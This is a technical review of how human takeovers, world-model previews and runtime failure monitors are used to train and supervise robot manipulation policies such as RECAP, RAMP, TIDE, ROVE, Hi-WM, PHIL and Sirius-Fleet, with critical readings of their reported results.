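Learning from the robot's mistake is harder, because the takeover doesn't show which action was to blame. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robotics company's account of its own method, describes a robot that struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The insertion may fail because the robot grasped the handle at the wrong angle much earlier. Researchers call the search for the responsible action credit assignment.

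*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real takeovers and found that operators' corrections are also suboptimal, and that people step in when progress stalls. If stalling is the main trigger, people may be slow to interrupt a robot that is moving quickly but about to make a mistake.

### RECAP: did the action beat expectation?

Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in November 2025. The method trains a vision-language-action model without a world model, but the best-known attempt to add one builds directly on RECAP.

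RECAP first trains a value function, a network that predicts from camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. If the prediction falls by more than the number of steps taken, the robot's recent actions were better than expected. RECAP labels those actions "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". The policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, given their labels. When the robot is deployed, the label is always positive, so the policy produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

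The operator's actions get a positive mark whatever the value function predicts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) concede in *π*0.6* that this has drawbacks, because operators don't always act optimally and a takeover can itself disrupt the task.

In each round, the robot attempts the task many times, and people judge each attempt, take over in some, and reset the scene. For box assembly, each round had 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. The value function and policy then train on all the data collected for that task. Both restart from their pretrained versions each round, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift.

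Data collected on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. But takeovers don't account for all of the improvement. In a T-shirt folding test, the robot learned only from its own attempts, 300 per round, and worked 50% faster after two rounds. In another test without takeovers, two rounds of 600 attempts removed a particular folding mistake, and the robot then succeeded 97% of the time. Leaving out the robot's own attempts made the laundry results worse. Amin and colleagues conclude that takeovers help to fix large mistakes and find solutions the robot wouldn't try, while its own practice refines the rest.

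Takeovers can also distort a value function. Suppose the robot often jams the portafilter, and an expert always frees it and finishes the job within 60 steps. If these episodes count as successes, the value function learns to predict success within 60 steps of a jam, even if the robot alone would never get the portafilter in. More generally, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALOE* that the stored data mix demonstrations, takeovers and attempts by older policies, so the learned values may not apply to the policy that will control the robot next. They therefore calculate each value from what the current policy would do from that point on. On four real tasks, with 60 trials each, this gave the highest success rate of the methods they compared.

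### RAMP: a world model that predicts images and progress

In *GigaBrain-0.5M*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a world model to RECAP and called the result RAMP. The world model is a video generator that the company GigaAI trained further on 4,000 hours of recordings from real robots. It uses the current images to predict what the scene will look like 12, 24, 36 and 48 steps later. It also predicts a value, which replaces RECAP's separate value function.

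The value is a forecast of the total reward from the current moment to the end of the episode. RAMP uses the same rewards as RECAP:

- 0 at the last step, if the episode succeeds
- −C at the last step, if it fails
- −1 at every other step

C is a large constant, chosen so that a failure always scores far below a slow success. In an episode that will succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. To judge an action, RAMP calculates its advantage from the rewards over the next n steps and the change in value:

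A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿvₙ − v₀

Here v₀ is the predicted value when the action starts, vₙ is the predicted value n steps later, and γ is the discount factor. If A exceeds a threshold, the action gets a positive mark.

For example, let γ be 1 and n be 10. The world model predicts that 100 steps remain, so v₀ is −100. Ten steps later it predicts that 85 remain. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot is five steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the object and the prediction rises to 115 steps, the advantage is −10 − 115 + 100 = −25.

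The policy receives the mark and also the predicted future, in compressed form. Training hides each of these inputs 20% of the time, so the robot can skip the world model when it has to react quickly. The whole method is a cycle of four stages:

1. The world model learns from recordings to predict future images and values.
2. The policy learns from demonstrations to act on these predictions.
3. The robot attempts the task, and experts take over when it gets into trouble. Software then cuts out the jerky transitions at the start and end of each takeover.
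4. The world model and the policy both train on the new recordings, and the robot returns to stage 3.

In stage 4, the world model trains on a mixture of old and new data, which Wang and colleagues say keeps the advantages from collapsing towards zero. They don't explain how a collapse would happen, but the formula suggests one way. A model trained mostly on smooth demonstrations will predict steady progress whatever the robot does. After any ten steps, it will predict that ten fewer remain, so the advantage is −10 − 90 + 100 = 0 for both a clean grasp and a fumble, and the marks contain no information. Recordings in which the robot fumbles and a person recovers train the model to raise its forecast at the fumble and lower it again during the recovery.

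RAMP reached near-perfect success rates at folding laundry, packing boxes and making espresso. On the last two tasks, it beat RECAP by about 30 percentage points. The team used its own version of RECAP, which was RAMP without the predicted images, on the same underlying robot model. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what the predicted images add, but it doesn't show how RAMP compares with Physical Intelligence's robots. The description of the comparison doesn't give the number of trials. With 20 trials per method, scores of 95% and 65% would differ by only six successes, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

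The world model's forecasts of progress were only slightly better than those of a RECAP-style value function. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.0621 instead of 0.0683. A measure of ranking, Kendall's tau, was 0.8018 instead of 0.7972, which means that both predictors put about 90% of pairs of moments in the right order. (A world model trained to predict only the value did worse than either, with an error of 0.0838.)

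A difference this small is unlikely to account for 30 points of success. The predicted images, which only RAMP's policy receives, are a more likely cause. This is supported by another experiment, in which one policy learned four tasks together before the robot had collected any data of its own. Adding the world model's predictions raised success at box packing by up to about 30 points. That result involved no takeovers, and no comparison isolates what takeovers added later. The accuracy test also used world models trained only on the original recordings, so it doesn't show whether takeovers improved the predictions.

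RAMP's world model also can't compare the outcomes of different actions, as a planner would need, because it forecasts one future before the policy has chosen an action. RAMP therefore runs no search that could exploit the model's errors, but a wrong forecast can still mislead the policy.

### TIDE: retraining while the robot works

RECAP and RAMP collect a batch of data, retrain, and then put the improved policy back on the robot. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does all of this in one session. Its system, TIDE, has a video model that predicts upcoming frames and an action generator that uses the video model's internal state to produce 50 actions at a time, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. Both first learn the task from demonstrations, then keep learning while the robot works.

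An operator with a virtual-reality controller watches the robot and can take over at any moment, then hand back control without restarting the episode. At the end, the operator confirms whether the task succeeded. TIDE keeps the successful episodes, including those that needed a takeover, and discards the rest. After every five episodes it keeps, it publishes a new checkpoint (a saved version of the networks), which the robot adopts before its next episode.

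TIDE labels actions by who made them. It has no value function and doesn't estimate whether an action was good. A 50-action chunk is labelled "human" if the operator made every movement in it and "policy" if the robot did. Training leaves out mixed chunks, so a takeover shorter than 1.7 seconds contributes no human examples. Both the video model and the action generator take the label as an input, and it is always set to "human" when the robot is in use. The robot can therefore learn how the task unfolds from its own movements, while the label steers it towards acting as a person would.

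In the session for inserting screwdriver bits, TIDE kept 41 episodes with 38,839 frames, or 21.6 minutes of movement. People controlled the robot in 3.69% of the frames, about 48 seconds in total. Five sixths of the training samples come from this session and the rest from the earlier demonstrations. The session's samples are split evenly between human and policy chunks. About 42% of all training samples therefore come from those 48 seconds, so one clumsy correction could have a large effect.

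Gu and colleagues then tested the robot without any takeovers, in 20 trials per method and task. On bit insertion, TIDE achieved 80.0% of the possible progress. It achieved 65.0% without the source labels and 67.5% with only the human chunks. Progress counts two milestones per trial, picking up the bit and inserting it, so the scores correspond to 32, 26 and 27 milestones out of 40. The differences are suggestive, but they amount to five or six milestones in one task, and Gu and colleagues did not repeat the sessions to see how much the results vary.

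They also tested whether learning during the session helps. In a comparison condition, the policy stayed fixed while people collected takeovers for the same length of time, and was then trained with the same number of updates. The final results were comparable. TIDE completed the same number of bit insertions, one more trial on each of two towel tasks, and two more when packing a chain into a box. Both methods made more progress than a policy trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations. TIDE's benefit is speed, since each session took less than an hour from the first attempt to the final checkpoint.

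Gu and colleagues trained eight checkpoints from the 41 bit-insertion episodes, but they describe no test that a checkpoint has to pass before it controls the robot. They also didn't test long-term retention, so catastrophic forgetting could go unnoticed. Because TIDE discards failed episodes, its video model never learns what an unrecovered mistake looks like.

### ROVE: takeovers of mixed quality

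TIDE has its policy act like a person, and RECAP marks every human correction as good. Both choices are risky when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, studies a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. One person supervises and pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset, must first match the robot's posture as closely as possible, and the robot then copies their movements. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or fumble before they make progress.

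ROVE therefore divides each episode into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. The rewards resemble RAMP's, with one addition. At the end of the adaptation stage, the episode receives a penalty of −500, the same as for a failure. A rescued episode thus no longer counts as an ordinary success, and the low value spreads back to the actions that made the rescue necessary. The position of the penalty matters because everything after it looks like part of a good recovery. When the penalty came at the start of the takeover instead, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, with the other settings unchanged. (ROVE's standard version, which looks less far ahead when it calculates advantages, reached 80%.)

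ROVE uses a value function to decide which of the operator's actions deserve a positive mark, as it does for the robot's own actions. This value function is deliberately optimistic. If half the recorded episodes that pass through a certain situation end with −50 points and half with −550, an ordinary value function would predict the average, −300. ROVE gives a weight of 0.7 to outcomes above its prediction and 0.3 to those below, so it predicts −200. The idea is that if someone has recovered from a situation, the robot can learn to do so too. But the method can't distinguish a skilful recovery from a lucky one, so it will also overrate situations that can only be escaped by luck.

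HG-DAgger, which simply imitates the operator, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained without takeovers, and it learned the operators' hesitation. Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). Some of the gain came from videos of people doing the tasks by hand, half of them failures, which helped train the value function. ROVE has no world model, but its result is relevant to systems that do. RAMP's value forecasts are also trained on takeovers, and its software removes only the jerky transitions at the start and end of a takeover, not every hesitant movement.

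### DEWO: learning from failures without copying them

*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DEWO, a method for world action models that keeps training their video predictions after deployment. DEWO trains these predictions on both successful and failed attempts, because a failed attempt is still an accurate record of what happened. It uses only the successes as examples of how to act.

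DEWO concentrates on turning points, where a small difference decides the outcome. In simulation, it restores the scene at regular intervals along a failed attempt and has the robot try again ten times from each point. It then takes the last point before the number of successes drops to zero and keeps a successful and a failed continuation from there. Training adds the words "Successful execution" or "Failed execution" to the task description, so the video model learns two different futures for almost the same scene. In use, a value function monitors progress. When progress stalls, DEWO shifts the robot's actions towards those the success description would produce.

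People don't take over in DEWO. On real robots, they look through the failed attempts, choose likely turning points, and return the objects and the robot to their positions at those points. The robot then tries again four times. People decide where the robot should practise without showing it what to do.

Zhan and colleagues tested two robot hands on putting four objects into a basket, with each object starting from nine positions. They ran ten trials for each combination of hand, object and position, or 720 per round, far more than in the other studies. Success rose from 20.6% to 28.9% after two rounds, with nearly all the improvement in the first. In the 29 combinations where the robot had succeeded at least once at the start, the rate rose from 51.0% to 71.7%. In the other 43, it never succeeded. The robot apparently became more reliable at what it could already do sometimes, but learned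 nothing new. A human takeover might help in those 43 combinations, because a person can demonstrate a solution that the robot never finds by itself.

The evidence for learning from failures in particular comes from simulation. With videos of failures added to the training data, success at watering a plant rose from 88.7% to 90.7%, and at folding glasses from 74.0% to 77.3%, gains of three and five trials out of 150. Most of the improvement in these tasks also depends on the shift in actions when progress stalls. Without that shift, the trained model scored 86.7% and 73.3%, compared with 88.7% and 72.0% before DEWO.

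Video prediction error was 33% lower on the first task and 18% lower on the second than with training on successful actions alone. But Zhan and colleagues measured this error only on successful episodes, so it doesn't show that the model got better at predicting failures. The model also doesn't receive the robot's actions as input, so it can learn what a failing attempt looks like, but a planner couldn't use it to predict which action would cause the failure.

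The same study found that learning from experience can make a model worse. On one of the models, three other methods, including RECAP, lowered the average success rate from 80.7% to between 76% and 77%. In the worst case, training another model further on its own successes cut its success rate with a pair of tongs from 62.7% to 22.7%. The study attributes such losses partly to the precision that robot hands require, since a small change in an action can break a grip.

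### What people do, and what the takeover rate measures

The systems differ in what they ask of people and in which components the resulting data change:

| System | What people do | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Demonstrate, take over, judge each attempt, reset the scene | Value function and policy |
| RAMP | Take over when the robot gets into trouble | World model (images and values) and policy |
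| TIDE | Take over, confirm each success | Video model and action generator |
| ROVE | Pause the robot, take over, film themselves doing the task | Value function and policy |
| DEWO | Study failures, choose turning points, restore the scene | Video model, action generator and value function |

Human help is expensive, so researchers like to show that the robot needs less of it over time. The usual measure is the takeover rate, the share of control steps in which a person controls the robot. *BEE* (2026) reports it alongside the success rate for tasks such as plugging in a phone. In TIDE's bit-insertion session, the takeover rate fell after the first episodes.

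A falling takeover rate can mean that the robot has improved or that the operator is paying less attention. Suppose a robot gets into trouble in 20 of its first 100 attempts, and the operator steps in every time. If the operator takes over only 10 times in the next 100 attempts, the robot may be getting into trouble half as often, or it may be getting into trouble as often as before while a tired or trusting operator misses half the cases. The records look the same, but in the second case ten attempts went wrong without correction.

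The rate also depends on when people choose to step in. In the ROVE trials, people controlled the robot for 25.50% of the time at the whiteboard but only 4.53% at the toaster. The robot started from similar success rates on both tasks, so the toaster task wasn't necessarily easier. Operators at the toaster usually let the robot miss the slot three to five times before they took over, which made the episodes longer and the human share smaller.

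Gu and colleagues say that the takeover rate doesn't measure how well the robot works alone, and that a fall in the rate isn't enough to show learning, since other things also change over time. So they tested the robot without takeovers. Their rate also leaves out the discarded episodes, which include the worst ones. The sessions with a fixed policy could serve as a control, since any fall in takeovers there would have to come from the operator or the circumstances. Another option would be to switch the robot back to its first policy late in a session without telling the operator. If takeovers stayed rare, the operator would have changed more than the robot.

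An inattentive operator affects the training data as well as the statistics. In TIDE, an attempt in which the robot scrapes the table and then succeeds goes into the training set like any other success. Lapses in attention also become more likely as the robot improves, because the operator has to watch for longer between the moments that need a takeover.

### Success and speed, but rarely harm

These trials measured how often the robot finished its task, how far it got, or how many tasks it completed per hour. Most covered two to four tasks on one type of robot. TIDE and ROVE used 20 or 30 trials per task, too few to reveal rare failures.

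The main results don't report how many collisions, broken objects or dangerous movements there were, during training or afterwards. They also don't show how many accidents the operators prevented, although a takeover is often an attempt to prevent one. For example, TIDE's test procedure includes safety stops, but a trial that ends in one is scored only by the milestones the robot had reached. A higher success rate can still mean less harm, for instance if the robot drops fewer things, and in RECAP's box-assembly task, people also counted a damaged box as a failure.

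The rewards used in RECAP, RAMP and ROVE don't account for how much damage a robot does. Every failure receives the same penalty, so a badly folded shirt counts as much as a broken espresso machine. If the task succeeds, anything the robot knocked over on the way lowers the reward only through the time it lost. A robot that learns from these rewards has an incentive to finish quickly but no separate incentive to be gentle. Operators can compensate by taking over when they see a rough movement. In ROVE, that would add a penalty to the episode. In RECAP, it would add an example of gentler handling, but the value function could still assign a higher value to the rough movement if it was faster.

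Collecting this missing information would take little extra work, because the operator is already watching and could press one button for "too slow" and another for "dangerous" when taking over. Takeovers marked "too slow" could train the policy to finish more often. Those marked "dangerous" would let researchers count near misses and add a penalty to the reward that applies whether or not the task succeeds.

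## Robot trials that collect corrections before the robot acts

Takeovers on a real robot use robot time and require resets, and if the operator takes over too late, the robot may break an object. If the operator can instead correct a prediction of what the robot is about to do, nothing breaks and there is less to reset. But people can only correct mistakes that appear in the prediction.

Some researchers show the operator a world-model video that includes how objects respond to the robot. Others draw only the gripper's planned path over the real scene.

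### Hi-WM: takeovers inside the world model

*Hi-WM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), released in April, moves takeovers into a learned world model. It starts with a policy that has already learned the task:

1. The policy runs inside the world model. It chooses actions, the model generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those images.
2. A person watches and takes over when the imagined rollout goes wrong or seems about to. They steer the imagined robot for a short time.
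3. The system saves intermediate states, so the person can rewind to a failure and record several different corrections from the same point.
4. The corrections join the training data, and the policy trains on them.

A world model can be rewound to exactly the same saved state every time, which is hard to match on hardware. In DEWO, people had to put the objects and the robot back by hand before the robot could try again. *WALL-SS* pairs recordings of a robot's mistake with a human correction in nearly the same scene, but treats them as close matches rather than exact alternatives.

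Li and colleagues tested Hi-WM on three real tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, folding a towel and routing a rope. They used two policies. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and the other was π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the success rates in *Push T on Push T Real-world*, *Fold Towel on Real-world Fold Towel* and *Route Rope on Real-world Route Rope*:

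| Task | Policy | Original policy | World model without human corrections | Hi-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Diffusion | 52.9% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Block | π0 | 76.5% | 79.4% | 97.1% |
| Towel | Diffusion | 42.1% | 76.3% | 92.1% |
| Towel | π0 | 55.3% | 78.9% | 97.4% |
| Rope | Diffusion | 47.0% | 70.6% | 94.1% |
| Rope | π0 | 64.7% | 82.4% | 100% |

On average, Hi-WM beat the original policy by 37.9 points and the baseline without human corrections by 19.0 points, so about half of the improvement came without human corrections. Hi-WM beat that baseline in all six comparisons, by 16 to 24 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The individual scores are less certain. The percentages are consistent with 34 trials per score for the block, 38 for the towel and 17 for the rope. If the perfect score rests on 17 trials, it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure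 rate of up to 16%.

### What a correlation of 0.953 can show

Li and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.953 between policies' success rates in the world model and in reality. A correlation this high suggests that developers could use the model to choose between policies without running each one on a robot.

The project page doesn't give the number of points used to calculate the correlation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.98 if the calculation used the 18 results in the table, but from about 0.62 to above 0.99 if it used only the six policies trained with Hi-WM.

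Even 18 data points would provide little information about rare failures. Real success rates in the table range from 42% to 100%. Over that range, with a correlation of 0.953, predicting real success from success in the model has a typical error of about five percentage points. That is larger than the four-point difference between a policy that fails once in 100 attempts and one that fails once in 20.

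Constant errors also don't affect a correlation. Suppose every policy drops the object in 10% of real attempts, and the model never shows these drops. Each policy then scores ten percentage points too high in the model, but the correlation can still be 1.

### Whole demonstrations recorded in a model

DROPJ's users played inside a world model to create clips for comparison, but people can also record complete demonstrations there. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), an operator steers an imagined robot with a keyboard or a simple control device, and the system saves the actions and predicted images in the same format as real data.

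Such recordings seem to work better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. *DreamFAR* (2026) tested them on putting three bags of chips into a basket, with 10 trials per policy. Adding 75 imagined demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled the result, to 63%, but the test didn't include a policy trained on 150 real demonstrations. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), policies trained on each task with only imagined demonstrations had some success on all four tasks, but less than policies trained on real demonstrations.

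*HIER* first prepares the policy with imagined rollouts, then has people correct it on the real robot. This brings back some of the hardware use that Hi-WM avoids, but each correction responds to something that really happened. HIER reports nearly 100% success on several tasks with few demonstrations.

### Planned motion in a headset

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, in which an operator watches a real robot through a headset that draws the policy's own plan into the room, with one coloured trail for each fingertip of the gripper. PHIL does not use a learned world model. Each plan covers 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, so the operator gets at most that much warning. The robot executes the first half second, and then a new plan replaces the rest.

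If the plan looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the robot. During the takeover, the headset keeps showing the policy's new plans, but the robot doesn't execute them. When a plan looks right again, the operator lets go.

PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions that the robot actually executed from the same moment. It treats the pair as a preference and applies the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy's imitation error taking the place of the reward:

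P(correction preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ⁻ − ℓ⁺)))

Here ℓ⁻ is the policy's error in reproducing the rejected plan, ℓ⁺ is its error in reproducing the correction, and β controls how sharply the formula responds to the difference. Training makes the correction easier for the policy to reproduce than the rejected plan. The policy also keeps training on the original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four tasks, such as putting a carrot into a pot and closing the lid. Each policy learned from five correction episodes and then had 25 trials per task. With a diffusion policy, PHIL averaged 70.3% success, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, PHIL averaged 76.9% on three of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger.

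In this comparison, HG-DAgger learned from ordinary takeovers, made without the headset. The two methods therefore differed both in when people stepped in and in how the policy learned. Further tests, which used the fewest demonstrations, separate these effects. The average success rates over the four tasks were:

| How the policy learned | Ordinary takeovers | Mixture | Takeovers with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
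| Imitating corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Preferring corrections to rejected plans (PHIL) | 31% | 12% | 54% |

Earlier correction barely helped a policy that imitated the operator, and it made towel folding slightly worse. PHIL benefited much more, but its success rate fell sharply when three of the five episodes contained ordinary takeovers. This could be a problem in practice, because an operator with 1.5 seconds' warning will sometimes step in too late. Imitating a mixture of corrections came within two points of PHIL's best result.

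The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Policies trained on ordinary takeovers often performed recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Over 120 successful episodes, HG-DAgger policies did this 214 times after training on ordinary takeovers and 21 times after training on takeovers with a preview. The trials measured success, partial progress and needless recoveries, so they don't show how many collisions or drops the preview prevented.

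### Planned motion on a phone

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects corrections without a robot, and it too has no learned world model. The user carries a phone mounted on a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper. A server runs the policy on the phone's images and sends back a planned path, which the phone draws over the camera view as a row of virtual coins. Where the path looks wrong, the user demonstrates a better movement with the gripper. The server retrains the policy on a mixture of old demonstrations and new corrections, and within minutes the phone shows the updated policy's plans.

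On a block-sorting task, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations and then given 50 corrections scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for a policy corrected on a real robot in the style of DAgger. With 20 trials each, the scores are effectively tied, but each correction took 56 seconds on average, compared with 92 on the real robot. In a separate test, users could look for weak spots by requesting a new plan at any moment. This cut the time per useful correction from 76 seconds to 39, with about the same final score.

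Seeing the robot's current plan can also improve the corrections. In towel folding, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 when an expert recorded corrections after watching videos of the robot's failures. The score rose to 0.88 with RoboPocket, which shows the plan.

RoboPocket's users may not reach the situations the robot would reach by itself, because their hands move differently than the robot does. Fang and colleagues therefore don't claim DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

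PHIL and RoboPocket can both show that the gripper is about to miss a cup or hit a shelf, but not whether the cup will stay in the gripper. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a planned path can't reliably reveal failures that depend on force, friction or how much a material gives way.

### When the predicted grasp holds and the real one slips

A world model predicts what happens to the objects a robot handles, but its prediction can be wrong in a way that the viewer has no reason to question. Suppose a policy grips a wet glass with slightly too little force. The world model learned from recordings in which almost every closed gripper lifted its object, so it generates a video in which the glass rises with the gripper and lands on the shelf. The person watching sees a success and doesn't take over, so no correction enters the training data and the policy's grip stays the same. When the real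 robot then tries to lift the glass, it slips and breaks.

(Too little grip force is one of the faults that Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use to test world models for over-optimistic predictions.)

Watching more rollouts doesn't solve this. If the policy grips too weakly in one of every ten attempts, 50 imagined rollouts will contain about five weak grasps, and the person will correct none of them because they look successful in imagination. Even after the person has fixed every visible mistake and the policy succeeds in all its imagined rollouts, the real robot will still drop one glass in ten.

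Corrections can even teach the policy new errors. Suppose the person takes over to straighten the glass and uses a grip that holds in the model but would slip on the real robot. The recording looks like a successful correction, so the policy learns to imitate it. On the real robot, the person would have felt or seen the glass slip and tried something else.

Recordings of real failures can improve a world model's predictions, but the model can still miss failures. *WMPO* (2025) describes a world model that had learned that a square part won't fit onto a stick when the two are misaligned. In one case, its prediction was accurate until the last frame but didn't show the square getting stuck. Such misses were relatively rare in the validation data, but an operator watching that rollout would have had no mistake to correct until the very end, if at all.

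### Which errors people can see

Some errors are easy to recognise, such as an object that vanishes, changes shape or moves before anything touches it. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) gives an AI judge instructions based on several of these signs. For example, if an object keeps moving towards its goal after the gripper has withdrawn, the judge must not credit the robot with that movement.

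People are fairly consistent when they judge generated robot videos. In *RoboProbe* (2026), two annotators checked 761 of these videos for five types of violation and agreed on 86% to 95% of them, depending on the type. Two annotators can agree and still be wrong about what would happen in reality, for example when a weak grasp looks firm to both of them.

*WorldPhy* notes that visible errors can also be easy to miss, since they may be brief and fill only a small part of the picture. Its annotators rechecked the errors they had marked when an AI model couldn't explain them. But someone supervising an imagined rollout has to decide while it is running, and Hi-WM's rewind function helps only if they notice that something went wrong.

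In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the robot movements in generated videos would work in a physics simulator. They used 11 versions of eight models to generate videos for 101 tasks, then extracted the movements and executed them. AI judges' scores for physical plausibility had almost no correlation with success (−0.03).

People did better than the AI judges. Four annotators rated how likely the movements were to work, and the three models they rated highest also had the three highest success rates. These are averages over many videos, so they don't show that people can tell which attempts will fail. The best model succeeded only 17% of the time. Converting video to movement caused some of the failures, since even movements extracted from recordings of real simulator runs succeeded only 60% of the time.

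Force and friction are much harder to judge by eye. Two videos of a gripper closed around a glass can look identical even if only one grip is strong enough. In *FeelWorld* (2026), which adds touch sensing to a world model, the image error of a camera-only model was 43% higher around contact, when an object may slip or get stuck. Touch data can improve the predictions, but the operator also needs to see the predicted force. Fang and colleagues suggest adding force or touch to the display. In the wet-glass example, a warning colour on the fingertips could prompt the operator to tighten the grip, but only if the model had learned from real grasps how much force a wet glass needs.

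## Tests of monitors and safety filters built on world models

An operator who previews a robot's plan can miss a weak grip because it looks firm, and one who watches a real robot for hours will miss other things. A program can do part of the watching if people first label examples of what must not happen, such as images of a spill or the moments before someone had to take over. These labels set a limit on the robot's behavior rather than teach it the task. The limit can apply to any policy that controls the robot, and even to a person who steers it by remote control.

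Labeling a spill after it happens can't prevent it, so the program also has to use a world model to predict trouble. If trouble is predicted, a runtime monitor calls a person, while a safety filter replaces the action.

### Takeovers as labels for trouble

Training a failure detector normally requires examples of failures, but a careful operator prevents most of them. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) uses human takeovers instead, because people who take control have usually just seen something go wrong. The method labels the moments before each takeover "failure", the person's own steering "intervention" and the rest "normal", and trains a classifier to distinguish them.

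While the robot works, a transition model and the policy together simulate 200 possible futures, each 10 steps long. The monitor calls a person if the predicted states are too unlike any in the demonstrations, or if the classifier predicts failure in at least 5 of the last 10 states. The person then watches, and takes over only if they see a reason to. After each round, the policy and the monitor train on the new recordings.

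In the first round a person has to watch everything, since there are no takeovers to learn from yet. By the third round, the robot and its helper together succeeded more often than an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, did with a similar number of interventions. In simulation, they succeeded in 100% of attempts at nut assembly (88.1% for ThriftyDAgger) and 98.7% at threading (77.5%). On a real robot, they succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at packing coffee pods (57.5%) and 82.9% at assembling gears (70.0%).

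These figures include the person's skill at rescuing the robot. To test the monitor alone, Liu and colleagues had someone watch whole attempts and step in freely, then divided the number of steps flagged by both the person and the monitor by the number flagged by at least one of them. The result was between 0.205 and 0.317, depending on the task. If the person and the monitor flagged equal numbers of steps, they agreed on only a third to a half of the steps each flagged. Some of the mismatch is due to timing. The three rival monitors scored lower, from 0.044 to 0.197.

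The study describes the competing monitors' errors but doesn't count them. Monitors that rely on disagreement between several policies raised false alarms when the gripper opened or closed. Another monitor, which flags images it can't reconstruct, missed failures that change only a few pixels, such as a part that just misses its hole. One person per task supplied all the judgements, so each monitor learned what a single person considered trouble.

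### Sirius-Fleet

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended this approach to many tasks at once. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, works as follows:

1. A visual world model learns from recordings of many tasks, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. For each task, a small classifier learns to recognise the latent states that preceded takeovers.
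3. A separate test measures unfamiliarity. It sorts the task's recorded latent states into clusters and measures how far a new state lies from the nearest cluster's centre.
4. During use, the world model samples 20 possible futures. If the classifier or the unfamiliarity test flags them, the system calls a person.
5. After each round, the policy, the classifiers and the clusters are updated with the new recordings.

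The shared world model predicted future latent states more accurately than models trained on single tasks. But the predictor, as the paper defines it, receives only past latent states and not the robot's next action, which the 2023 version did receive. It therefore forecasts how such scenes usually continue, and may fail to signal a problem when the policy is about to do something unusual.

A fixed limit on unfamiliarity would cause too many calls for tasks the robot has mastered, so Sirius-Fleet adapts it. The limit is a percentile θ of the distances measured in ordinary recordings. With *a* as the share of steps that the robot handles without a person,

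θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · exp(−3.2a)

If the robot handles 20% of the steps, θ is about 86, and the test flags about the most unusual 14% of ordinary states. At 90%, it flags about 6%. The printed formula has the human share in the exponent, which would make the test strictest for the tasks the robot handles best, but the accompanying text and plot suggest the version above.

Under this rule, fewer takeovers count as evidence of a better robot. From the second round on, however, people check the robot only when the system calls them. A failure that the monitor misses produces no takeover, so it adds no label to the classifier's training data and makes the robot look more competent than it is. The limit then loosens further. Occasional rounds with full supervision would reveal failures that the monitor misses.

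Over three rounds, combined success stayed above 95% on 12 kinds of simulated kitchen task and 10 real tasks. The policy's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. Liu and colleagues again compared the monitor with a person who watched everything. On five simulated tasks, the overlap between the two ranged from 99.4% for setting up a coffee mug to 45.0% for turning off a tap. They don't define overlap exactly, but if it is the share of the person's interventions that the monitor also flagged, the monitor missed more than half of them on the tap task. They give no figure for false alarms.

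The tasks were also forgiving. Nothing moved quickly, so a person who arrived a little late could usually still repair the mistake.

### Needless calls when failures are rare

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its attempts, and a monitor is 95% accurate on both kinds of case, so it catches 95% of the failures and stays silent in 95% of the successes. In 100,000 attempts there are 1,000 failures, and the monitor catches 950. There are also 99,000 successes, and it raises a false alarm in 4,950 of them. Only 16% of the calls are about a real failure. The result depends heavily on how good the robot already is:

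| Robot's failure rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless calls | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |

As the robot improves, real calls become rare, but the number of needless ones barely changes. A person who finds nothing wrong 49 times out of 50 has good reason to stop looking carefully. For half the calls to be real at a 1% failure rate, the monitor could raise false alarms in only about 1% of successful attempts.

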